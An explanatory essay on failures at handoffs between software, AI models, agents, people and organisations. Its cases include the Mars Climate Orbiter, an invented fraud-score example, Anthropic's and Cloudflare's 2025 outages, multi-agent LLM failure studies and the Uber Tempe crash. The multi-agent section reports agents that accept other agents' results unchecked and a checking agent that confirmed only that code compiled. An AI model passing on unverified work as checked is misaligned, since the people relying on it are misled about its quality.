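# Failures at handoffs in deployed AI systems, and why they are hard to attribute

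## What a handoff failure is

An AI system in everyday use, such as a company's chatbot or hiring tool, is usually a chain that includes a model from one firm, software from another, staff who act on the output, and suppliers behind all of them. A *handoff* is any point where one component, person or organisation in the chain passes data, work or control to another. Failures at handoffs are hard to attribute to a particular part, step, person or organisation. Engineers faced this problem long before AI, and one well-documented case is the loss of a spacecraft.

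### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite for Mars, in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, minutes after it fired its main engine to enter orbit. Lockheed Martin Astronautics had built the spacecraft and ran its day-to-day operations, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. During the nine-month cruise, the spacecraft periodically fired small thrusters to remove momentum that had built up in its flywheels, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. Ground software calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which the JPL navigators used to model the trajectory.

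The ground software wrote the impulse in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a firing of 10 pound-force seconds gave the craft about 44.5 newton-seconds of impulse, and the trajectory model counted it as 10 newton-seconds. Both programs ran as their programmers had written them, and neither crashed or raised an alarm.

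NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains why such a small error destroyed the mission. The thruster firings came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the craft's lopsided solar array. The original plan was to flip the craft daily to cancel the effect, but engineers later dropped the flip and nobody told the navigators. Format errors kept the navigators from using the file for the first four months. Within a week of starting to use it, in April 1999, they noticed that something was wrong, but most of the thrust pointed across the line of sight from Earth, and Doppler tracking measures only motion along that line. They raised the problem by e-mail instead of through the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies.

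The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. In the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before the engine burn it was as low as 110. The craft could survive down to about 80. A corrected calculation afterwards put the closest approach at 57. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the factor of 4.45 was discovered two days later.

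The Orbiter's ground software violated a written interface specification that required newton-seconds, so the fault lay in one of the system's parts as well as in the handoff between them.

### Component failure and handoff failure

A *component failure* happens when an identifiable part does not do what its specification requires. A *handoff failure* happens because the two sides of a handoff rely on different assumptions, or because each leaves a task to the other and neither does it.

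The Orbiter fits both definitions. Its loss was a component failure because the ground software departed from its specification. It also involved a clash of assumptions across a handoff, because the software's output was in pounds and the navigators assumed newtons. An end-to-end test of the ground software against the interface specification would have exposed the clash, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had run one. NASA (2009) attributed the loss as much to this missing verification as to the contractor's units. The two categories therefore overlap, and an investigator who must assign each accident to only one will leave out part of the explanation in a case like this.

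Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) argues that a handoff can fail even when every part does exactly what its specification says, and she built her method of accident investigation on this claim. In engineering, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, since nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. A set of parts can therefore all meet their requirements and still produce a crash. Leveson calls this a *component interaction accident*.

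Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, the Orbiter's companion mission, which NASA lost later in 1999 even though its landing legs and software both met their requirements. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also produced spurious signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, which was expected behaviour. The project had told the software engineers that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines and the Lander fell the rest of the way.

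This is only the likely explanation. According to the *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* that SpaceNews published, the review board found compelling evidence for it, but no flight data confirm it, and the board could not rule out other explanations, such as a landing site that no lander would have survived. The example's logic holds even if the explanation is wrong, but the history is less certain than Leveson's telling suggests.

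An obvious reply to Leveson is that the specification is also a component, so the loss of the Lander was a component failure like any other. If the software engineers worked from a wrong or incomplete description of the signals, then whoever wrote that description made a mistake. Leveson's own wording allows this reading, because she attributes such accidents to "system design errors", and someone must have made those errors.

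The reply is right that somebody made a mistake, but it does not address the practical question of where the mistake can be seen. An inspector who tested the legs against the requirements for legs would have passed them, and would have passed the software too. The mistake shows only when somebody compares the two sets of requirements, and making either part more reliable does not remove it. The remaining distinction is therefore about where to look and what to repair.

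The reply also assumes that a specification existed and that someone was responsible for writing it. Both were true for the Lander, because one project oversaw the legs and the software. A product that connects one company's language model to another company's database may have no document covering the connection and no one responsible for writing one.

AI also complicates Leveson's side of the argument. She notes that there can be no failure where nobody has specified or even assumed a requirement. A general-purpose language model seldom comes with a written requirement for how to treat a half-legible invoice, so one could excuse almost any of its mistakes as "not a component failure" and classify them all as handoff failures. The definition above is meant to prevent that. If a model adds up a clear invoice wrongly, that is a component failure, because everybody assumed it would add correctly,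 whether or not anyone wrote that down. To call something a handoff failure, one has to name the two sides and show either the assumptions that conflicted or the task that both left undone.

### Three kinds of handoff

The simplest handoffs are between two pieces of software. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hiring tool in which one program reads text off scanned documents, another extracts the relevant passages, and a model predicts how good the candidate is. Suppose the scanning program returns an empty field whenever it cannot read a line, and the scoring model treats an empty field as "no experience". A candidate with a smudged page then loses an interview, because a blank means "unreadable" in one program and "no experience" in the other. The handoff can also fail when everyone involved knows about bad scans. The makers of the scanning program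 might expect their customers to weed them out, while the customers expect the program to reject them, so nobody checks.

Work also passes between machines and people. For example, a customer-service chatbot might transfer a caller to a human agent with a one-line summary, "customer verified". The chatbot's designers meant that the caller had typed an e-mail address that was on file, but the agent takes it to mean a full identity check and changes the bank details on the account. A task can also be dropped in the same setting. The designers left refund requests to the staff, but the agent assumes that the chatbot has already submitted the one in the transcript, so no one submits it and the customer is left waiting for the money.

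Handoffs also happen between teams or companies. Hopkins and her co-authors describe an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, and a second adapts it for medical use with data from two unrelated hospitals. The model's supplier may issue updates because it believes customers always want the newest version, while the app's maker expects to keep receiving the model it tested. Hopkins and her colleagues warn that such an update can break products built on the model. A task can also be left undone if, for example, the supplier thinks checking drug names is the medical specialists' job and the app's maker thinks such a basic check must have come with the model.

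The medical app's failure is harder to trace to its source than the Orbiter's was. The Orbiter's investigators could open a file and read numbers in the wrong unit. Adapting a model to new data blends the contributions, which Hopkins and colleagues compare to a soup, so it is hard to separate what the original supplier put into the finished model from what the hospitals' data did to it.

Handoffs are not defects in themselves. Splitting up work lets firms specialise and lowers costs, and some systems that depend on handoffs are very safe. Air traffic controllers, for example, routinely pass aircraft from one sector to the next. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that this is safe because the system's designers deliberately kept the sectors apart, limited what passes between them, and left enough room between aircraft for a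 controller to correct a mistake.

### Cause, responsibility and liability

"Whose fault was it?" combines three questions: what produced the harm (*cause*), who should have prevented it (*responsibility*), and who must pay or be punished for it (*liability*).

In the Orbiter case, cause and responsibility lay with different parties. The wrong units came from software supplied by the contractor, Lockheed Martin. Yet in an early public statement, which SpaceRef carried under the title *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA, the customer, said that "the problem here was not the error". It blamed its own systems engineering, and the checks that should have detected the error.

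The party that causes a harm, the party that should have prevented it, and the party that pays for it can all be different. In an invented case, a *developer*, the party that builds a model, releases an update that sometimes drops the word "not" from a summary. The *integrator*, the party that builds the model into a medical transcription app, had promised to test every update but skipped this one. A clinic is the *deployer*, the party that puts the product to use. One of its patients must not take penicillin, but the summary says she must, and a doctor who trusts the summary prescribes it. The developer's update caused the harm, and the integrator should have prevented it. If the law in that country lets the patient sue only the clinic, the clinic pays.

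All three of those answers can be correct, and none settles the other two. Arguments about AI accidents often go wrong because one person is talking about the update and another about the broken promise. Real cases are also messier than this one. The doctor or a pharmacist might have noticed the problem too, and each additional person makes it harder to hold any one of them responsible, which philosophers call the *problem of many hands*.

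### How common handoff failures are

No reliable figure exists for the share of AI incidents that are handoff failures. Public records could not supply one, because they mostly describe harms and products and seldom describe how a fault moved through the system.

Several bodies, including the OECD, collect reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone, held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to its founder, Sean McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, though several reports can describe the same incident. The database's *List of taxonomies* shows what coders record about incidents. One scheme covers the kind of harm and the sector where it happened. Another covers the domain of risk, the timing, the intent and the "entity" that was the main cause. For that last field, a count in the database lists 699 incidents under AI, 281 under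 humans and 8 under "other". A coder classifying the case of the smudged page and the empty field would have to pick one of the three. A handoff failure between two programs would most naturally go under "AI", so the 8 incidents under "other" should not be read as the handoff failures.

One scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, does cover causes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes it as an analysis that connects a system's goals and methods with the technical factors behind a failure. It comes closest to what a count of handoff failures would need, but its listed fields are the system's goal, its technology and its known technical failure, with no field for what one party assumed about another.

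Better coding of incidents would help only so much, because the reports themselves lack detail. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two expert reviewers independently classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of the harm scored 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The update lists incomplete reports as one likely reason. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but severity is much easier to observe than what an engineer at one company believed about another company's software.

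Even with perfect reports, the share of incidents that are handoff failures would depend on which incidents are included in the total. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* tagged 51% of reported incidents as intentional. Many of these are frauds and deepfakes, in which the software may have worked as its user intended. Including them would make handoff failures look rarer than they are among accidents.

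The companies hold the missing details, if anyone does. McGregor observes that accident records are useful safety data but also potential evidence in product-liability claims, which makes them politically difficult to collect. Sometimes even the companies do not have the details. Microsoft's security team says in its advice on responding to AI incidents that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect. It adds that privacy defaults such as minimal logging and short retention limit the record of what the user saw and what data the model accessed.

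## Mismatched assumptions between models, software and AI agents

Once the format errors in the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster file were fixed, the navigation software could read the file and accepted every number in it, but the numbers were in the wrong unit. Programs that exchange data with machine-learning models can fail in the same way, and have more opportunities to do so, because retraining a model can change what its output means.

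### How a fault crosses a software boundary unseen

Programs that exchange data usually check its form. A receiving program might reject a message if a field is missing, or if a score that should lie between 0 and 1 is 7. These checks do not cover what the score means. If whoever supplies the score changes its meaning but not its form, the message still passes the check, the receiving program keeps acting on the old meaning, and neither program logs an error. The damage appears later and elsewhere, for example in a monthly loss figure that neither programming team reads.

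In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) explain why machine learning makes the problem of mismatched assumptions worse. Strict boundaries between pieces of software depend on somebody writing down what each piece must do, and developers turn to machine learning precisely when they cannot write that down. Data dependencies are also harder to track, because a compiler can work out which pieces of code depend on which others, but few tools do the same for data.

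One example is a signal that has been slightly wrong for a long time. A model trained on it has probably learned to compensate for the error. If the team that supplies the signal then corrects it, the model keeps compensating, and its predictions suddenly get worse. An investigator who looks upstream for a part that deteriorated will not find one, because the supplier only fixed a mistake.

Sculley and colleagues also object to passing predictions as bare numbers. They would attach information about which model produced each number and how other programs should use it. For the Orbiter, that would have meant writing the unit beside each figure.

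### An invented example: the fraud score

A bank's model gives every card payment a fraud score between 0 and 1. Code written by another team blocks any payment that scores 0.8 or more. In one week the bank handles 100,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The code blocks 900 of the fraudulent payments and 100 honest ones.

The model team then retrains the model. The new version ranks payments from most to least suspicious in the same order as the old one, but each score is lower because it is the square of the old score. A payment that used to score 0.95 now scores about 0.90, and the code still blocks it. One that used to score 0.85 now scores about 0.72 and goes through. Suppose 300 fraudulent and 80 honest payments had old scores between 0.80 and about 0.89. On the same week's payments, the results change as follows.

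| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds blocked, out of 1,000 | 900 | 600 |
| Honest payments blocked | 100 | 20 |
| All payments blocked | 1,000 | 620 |
| Share of blocked payments that are frauds | 90% | 97% |
| Share of all payments handled correctly | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Quality of the ranking | same | same |

The bank now misses 400 frauds a week instead of 100, but the model team sees nothing wrong. The team judges its models by a common metric, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen honest payment. This depends only on the order of the scores, which has not changed. The payments team may even think things have improved, since a larger share of blocked payments are frauds and fewer honest customers complain.

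This meets the definition of a handoff failure because the model team assumed that only the order of the scores mattered, while the payments team assumed that 0.8 would always mean the same degree of suspicion. Sculley and colleagues note that people often set a threshold by hand, and that it may stop being valid when the model is updated. They suggest setting it automatically from held-out data. In the bank's case, a threshold of 0.64, the square of 0.8, would restore all the old decisions.

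Replaying last week's payments through both versions of the model, together with the blocking rule, would have caught the fault before release. Comparing the decisions would have shown 380 payments that the old version blocked and the new one let through, with none going the other way. The test has to include the rule, but model teams tend to leave it out of their own tests because it belongs to the other team.

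Monitoring after release would also have worked, though some kinds are slower than others. Sculley and colleagues recommend comparing how often a model predicts something with how often it happens. Here the system flags 620 payments as fraud while 1,000 are fraudulent, but the bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes a charge, perhaps weeks later. A count of blocked payments doesn't depend on that information, and it falls by 38% in the first week. Sculley and colleagues also propose limiting how often a system may take an action, with an alert when it reaches the limit. This would have helped the bank only if somebody had set a minimum as well as a maximum.

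### Consumers the supplier does not know of

The replay works only if the model team knows that the blocking rule exists. Suppose the bank's loan department also reads the fraud scores from a log file and refuses credit to anyone with a recent score above 0.8, but nobody has told the model team. Even a careful replay of the payments would miss the change in lending.

Sculley and colleagues call such a reader an *undeclared consumer*. They do not blame carelessness, because engineers working to a deadline will use the most convenient signal they can find unless a barrier stops them. They suggest access restrictions and strict service agreements, which make consumers known to the supplier. A supplier can also keep a frozen copy of the old version available until its consumers have tested the new one, but it must then maintain several versions, and the frozen one gradually goes out of date.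 All these remedies are easier within one company than between companies, where a supplier often cannot find out who its users are.

### Updates that are better on average

In the bank's case, the new model ranked payments no better than the old one, but an update that improves a model can break things too. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Despite the higher overall accuracy, the doctor may now make worse decisions about the patients for whom she trusts the system most.

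Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs that rely on the software still work afterwards. Bansal and colleagues carry this idea over to models with a *compatibility score*:

C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version got right)

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors, and 0 means the new version fails on every case the old one got right.

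To measure compatibility under ordinary training, they trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, for three prediction tasks and two types of model. The second classifier was always better overall. Compatibility ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. The lowest score was for a model that predicted deaths in hospital, where the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old version had got right. Most updates to a product in use involve a much smaller increase in training data, so these figures probably overstate the usual damage, but they do show that standard training does nothing to prevent it.

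As a remedy, Bansal and colleagues propose changing what training penalises. Ordinary training minimises a loss L, which measures how far the predictions are from the truth. They instead minimise L + λD, where D is the same loss counted only on cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how much weight D gets. Up to a point, this increased compatibility with little reduction in accuracy, but beyond that point accuracy fell.

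Like the bank's overall accuracy, the compatibility score hides the frauds that the new system newly misses, because honest payments are so numerous. The old system handled 99,800 payments correctly, and the new one still handles 99,500 of those correctly, so the score is 0.997. For frauds alone, it is 600 out of 900, or 0.67. A supplier therefore needs to know which cases its consumers care about before the score is much use.

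Bansal and colleagues focused mainly on human users. In a paid online game, they gave players an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time, then raised its accuracy to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. When the updated adviser made mistakes on new kinds of objects, players did worse than they would have without the update, because they had to relearn when to trust it. Code is more vulnerable than the players because it can't adapt. A line that blocks payments at a model score of 0.8 will keep using that threshold after the model changes.

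### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

In the late summer of 2025, three overlapping faults in the software and hardware that run Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse. The models themselves had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes each fault, but it is the company's own account and relies on records that outsiders cannot inspect.

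The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take much longer inputs, and its routing software started sending some ordinary requests to those servers. The servers answered these valid requests, but less well. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the software that spreads work across servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous message, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

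On 25 August engineers introduced a second fault by misconfiguring servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking at random from the likely ones. The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might get Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. This looks like a component failure, since the published account does not identify two sides with conflicting assumptions.

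In the third fault, the models calculated their probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. The compiler was working as designed. But two operations that should have identified the same token as most likely could now give different results, and sometimes that token was dropped from the candidates. Engineers had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), they deployed a proper fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

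However, removing the workaround exposed a separate bug that it had been hiding. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for certain configurations that method sometimes returned completely wrong results. As with the corrected signal in Sculley and colleagues' example, a genuine repair triggered the failure. Two kinds of explanation apply here too. The approximate method was a faulty component, and the engineers who removed the workaround were mistaken about what the rest of the system relied on.

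Anthropic's checks before release included benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials on a small group of users. They missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a model that sometimes picked a bad token could still reach the right final answer. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on evaluations with a lot of random variation. Engineers could not simply read the bad answers because Anthropic's privacy rules limited their access to users' conversations.

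The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in user feedback. Later the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them to the load-balancing change, because it was routine. The compiler bug was especially hard to pin down because it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

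Anthropic was still expanding its diagnosis in mid-September. On 12 September, *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, reported that one of the faults had also affected another model, Opus 3. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution, so nobody can say for certain how many of Sonnet 4's bad answers came from that fault. As one remedy, the company promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, where a misrouted request would show up.

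### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's network, which sits between many websites and their visitors, began returning error pages instead of the sites. The company called it its worst outage since 2019 and published a detailed explanation the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

One of the company's products uses a machine-learning model to score every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model needs a list of traits, or *features*, to consider. A database query generates this list every few minutes, and the network copies it to all its machines. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables to which they already had access. The query looked up a table's columns using the table's name, but did not specify a database. Before the change it returned only one set of columns, but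 afterwards it also returned duplicates from a second database.

The software therefore received a list that was in the correct format but too long. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had set aside memory for at most 200. When a list with more than 200 arrived, the software stopped with an error. The company gives the start of the trouble as 11:20 in its text and 11:28 in its timeline.

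Each part was reasonable on its own. The permission change did what the engineers wanted. The query was valid, and its writer had assumed, correctly at the time, that only one database would answer. The limit of 200 was a sensible precaution, set well above what was normally needed. Nobody had considered that the list might be wrong, because it came from inside the company. Among other remedies, Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as those that users supply.

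The team wrongly suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and then failing again, which is rare for an internal error. Engineers were applying the permission change gradually, so for a while only part of the database produced bad lists, and every five minutes the network received either a good list or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, then went down by coincidence, and some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both.

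The investigators also spent time on a storage service called Workers KV, which was failing only because it depended on the broken software. By 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors, they were confident that the feature list had triggered the outage. They stopped distributing new lists at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing by 14:30, though the last services did not recover until 17:06.

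Cloudflare was moving customers between two versions of its software at the time, and the same bad list affected them differently. The newer version visibly crashed. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who had set up rules to block bots turned away large numbers of real people. As in the fraud example, a rule in somebody else's system acted on a valid number that no longer meant what it used to, though here the error was reversed. A customer who checked only its own rule would have found it working as written.

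### Handoffs between language-model agents

An *AI agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Some systems split a task between several agents, so that one plans, another writes code and a third tests it. The agents mostly hand work to one another in ordinary sentences. Almost any sentence is a valid message, so checking only the form of messages catches very few errors.

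Where such systems do require a format, the agents can fail to follow it. *MASLab* (2025) compares many multi-agent methods in a single codebase and, in analysing their failures, singles out an unusually bad case, AgentVerse running on a small language model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. At one step the model had to list a set number of agents in a particular format. Format errors made up 52.89% of the system's failures on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 57.44% on a set of mathematics problems. These figures are weak evidence about larger or newer models. Failures of this kind are at least easy to notice, because the system produces no final answer.

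The failures that produce a plausible answer are harder to detect. An agent can lose the context of its task, for example when a long conversation pushes out an early instruction not to touch a certain file. It can also fail to pass on information that another agent needs. Or it can accept another agent's result without checking it, assuming someone else already has.

### The MAST study

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified such failures using traces, the recorded messages and actions of each run, from seven multi-agent systems. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) groups 14 kinds of failure into three broad classes.

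In one example, an agent in charge of a phone app needed a login from a supervising agent. The login name had to be a phone number, but the phone agent did not say so and the supervisor did not ask, so the login attempts kept failing. In another, a team of agents wrote a chess program, and the agent responsible for checking it made sure the code compiled but did not test whether it followed the rules of chess.

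According to *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, experts first developed the categories by closely analysing 150 traces. Annotators independently labelled 15 traces to test whether different people would apply the categories in the same way. Their agreement was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled all 1,642 traces, and its agreement with human annotators was 0.77.

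*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports somewhat different shares, which come from an earlier version of the study based on just over 200 traces.

| Class of failure | Earlier version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| System design and specification | 41.77% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | 32.35% |
| Verification of results | 21.30% | 23.5% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are proportions of the labelled failures and do not mean that agents misunderstood one another in a third of all runs. The broad pattern held as the collection grew, which is mildly reassuring. But the human agreement is based on only 15 traces, and a language model did most of the labelling, so any consistent bias in that model would affect all the shares.

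The middle row does not measure the share of handoff failures. Its largest item, at 13.2%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can happen inside a single agent. Cemri and colleagues count lost conversation history, at 2.8%, under system design. Withheld information accounts for only 0.85%. Missing, incomplete or incorrect verification accounts for 17.3%. Some of that is surely handoff failure, since results often go unchecked because each agent left the check to the other, but the labels don't show how much.

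*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied the MAST taxonomy to agents that estimated the probabilities of events. In one case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. This failure fits MAST's verification class well. In another, the agents criticised one another's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared, which the study classed as a breakdown in communication. In a third, the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, which did not match any single MAST category.

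*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a separate taxonomy that covers only communication. It allows several labels for one failure because several causes may interact. This seems right for handoffs. In the phone example, one agent did not share the information and the other did not ask for it, so labeling only one of these as the failure would be arbitrary. The study covers only runs of several rounds that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same lapses occur in runs that succeed. The labels in either taxonomy also do not identify the step that made a run fail. Other researchers have tried to find that step by automated search.

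*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* makes a different objection, that MAST concentrates on faults that designers build in, such as ambiguous instructions and badly defined roles, and so misses failures that develop silently while a system is running. The objection is only partly fair, since some of MAST's categories, such as lost history, do arise during a run. But it points to a real limit in the evidence. The same preprint cites a catalogue of 63 agent failures in commercial use, including endless loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would not record their cost.

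## When control passes between a machine and a person

Many companies guard against faults in automated systems by having a person watch the system and take over when it goes wrong. This adds another handoff, and the person usually receives control when something unusual is happening and there is little time to respond.

### Why people are poor backups

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks that they don't know how to automate. As a result, the operators no longer do the routine work but still have to handle emergencies.

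Skill fades without practice. An expert operator who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner, overshooting and having to correct instead of adjusting the process in a few smooth steps. The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills.

Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can watch a source of information for only about half an hour when very little is happening. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

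Someone who has only been watching also lacks a detailed picture of what the process is doing. In plants that people ran by hand, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over because of an alarm doesn't get that time.

People can also be mistaken about which mode a machine is in. Suppose a driver touches the brake, and this switches off her car's automatic steering. If she thinks it is still on, neither she nor the software is steering.

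People come to rely on a machine that is usually right. If a program has given good advice 500 times, checking the next piece feels like wasted effort. Bainbridge adds that a company often installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. If the decisions are too fast or complex to follow, the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable.

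Most of these problems get worse as the machine gets better, because people get less practice and have less reason to pay attention when failures are rare. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Removing people wouldn't necessarily make systems safer. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that few of the usual safety solutions would work without people's ability to adapt, and it objects to treating the variability of human performance only as something to eliminate or control.

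### The time needed for a safe takeover

A person can take over safely only if

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

The time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment at which the person could still prevent the harm.

Bainbridge concluded from this kind of comparison that a manual shutdown is acceptable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If the process can fail within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For failures that take longer than a few seconds but less than several minutes, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking, but this takes frequent training on a realistic simulator.

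The condition is easy to meet on paper, because designers can assume a small number for each item on the right. A driver who is watching the road may notice a hazard almost at once, but a driver who is looking at something else may use up all the available time just noticing it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, which drove along a mapped route with an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

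The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its sensors first detected the woman.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The classification changes to an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | It changes to a stationary vehicle |
| 3.9 | The software predicts that this "vehicle" will travel along the next lane |
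| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | It changes to a stationary bicycle |
| 2.5 | The software predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The classification changes to an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It changes to a bicycle directly in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
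| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The changing classifications mattered because the software predicted an object's path partly from its previous positions. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman who had been walking across the road for several seconds as stationary. When the classification stayed the same for long enough, the software predicted that she would move along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

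The software reported no faults during the trip, and its braking followed the design. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so it built in a one-second delay after the software detected an emergency. During that second the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but no alert told her that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently.

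The delay itself may have made less difference than it seems, because Uber also limited how quickly the software could increase its braking, to 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation suggests that braking within this limit as soon as the software detected the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the limit fourfold.

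The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake unit had no way to resolve conflicting commands from the two systems.

In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume perfect sensors. Volvo had also designed the pedestrian function for speeds of up to 43 mph, roughly how fast the car was travelling. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, the factory system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car considerably. Uber later changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting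 commands, so that both systems could run together.

Under Uber's arrangement, emergency braking for pedestrians worked differently depending on whether the operator or the software was driving. Differences like this can cause confusion about modes, but the NTSB found that the operator's knowledge of the system was not a factor in the crash.

The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that served as the system's display just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

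According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, after allowing 2.1 seconds for the car to stop. Someone watching the road would therefore probably have had enough time. The alert before the crash left the operator 0.2 seconds, which was too little for someone relying on it. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control 3 seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging.

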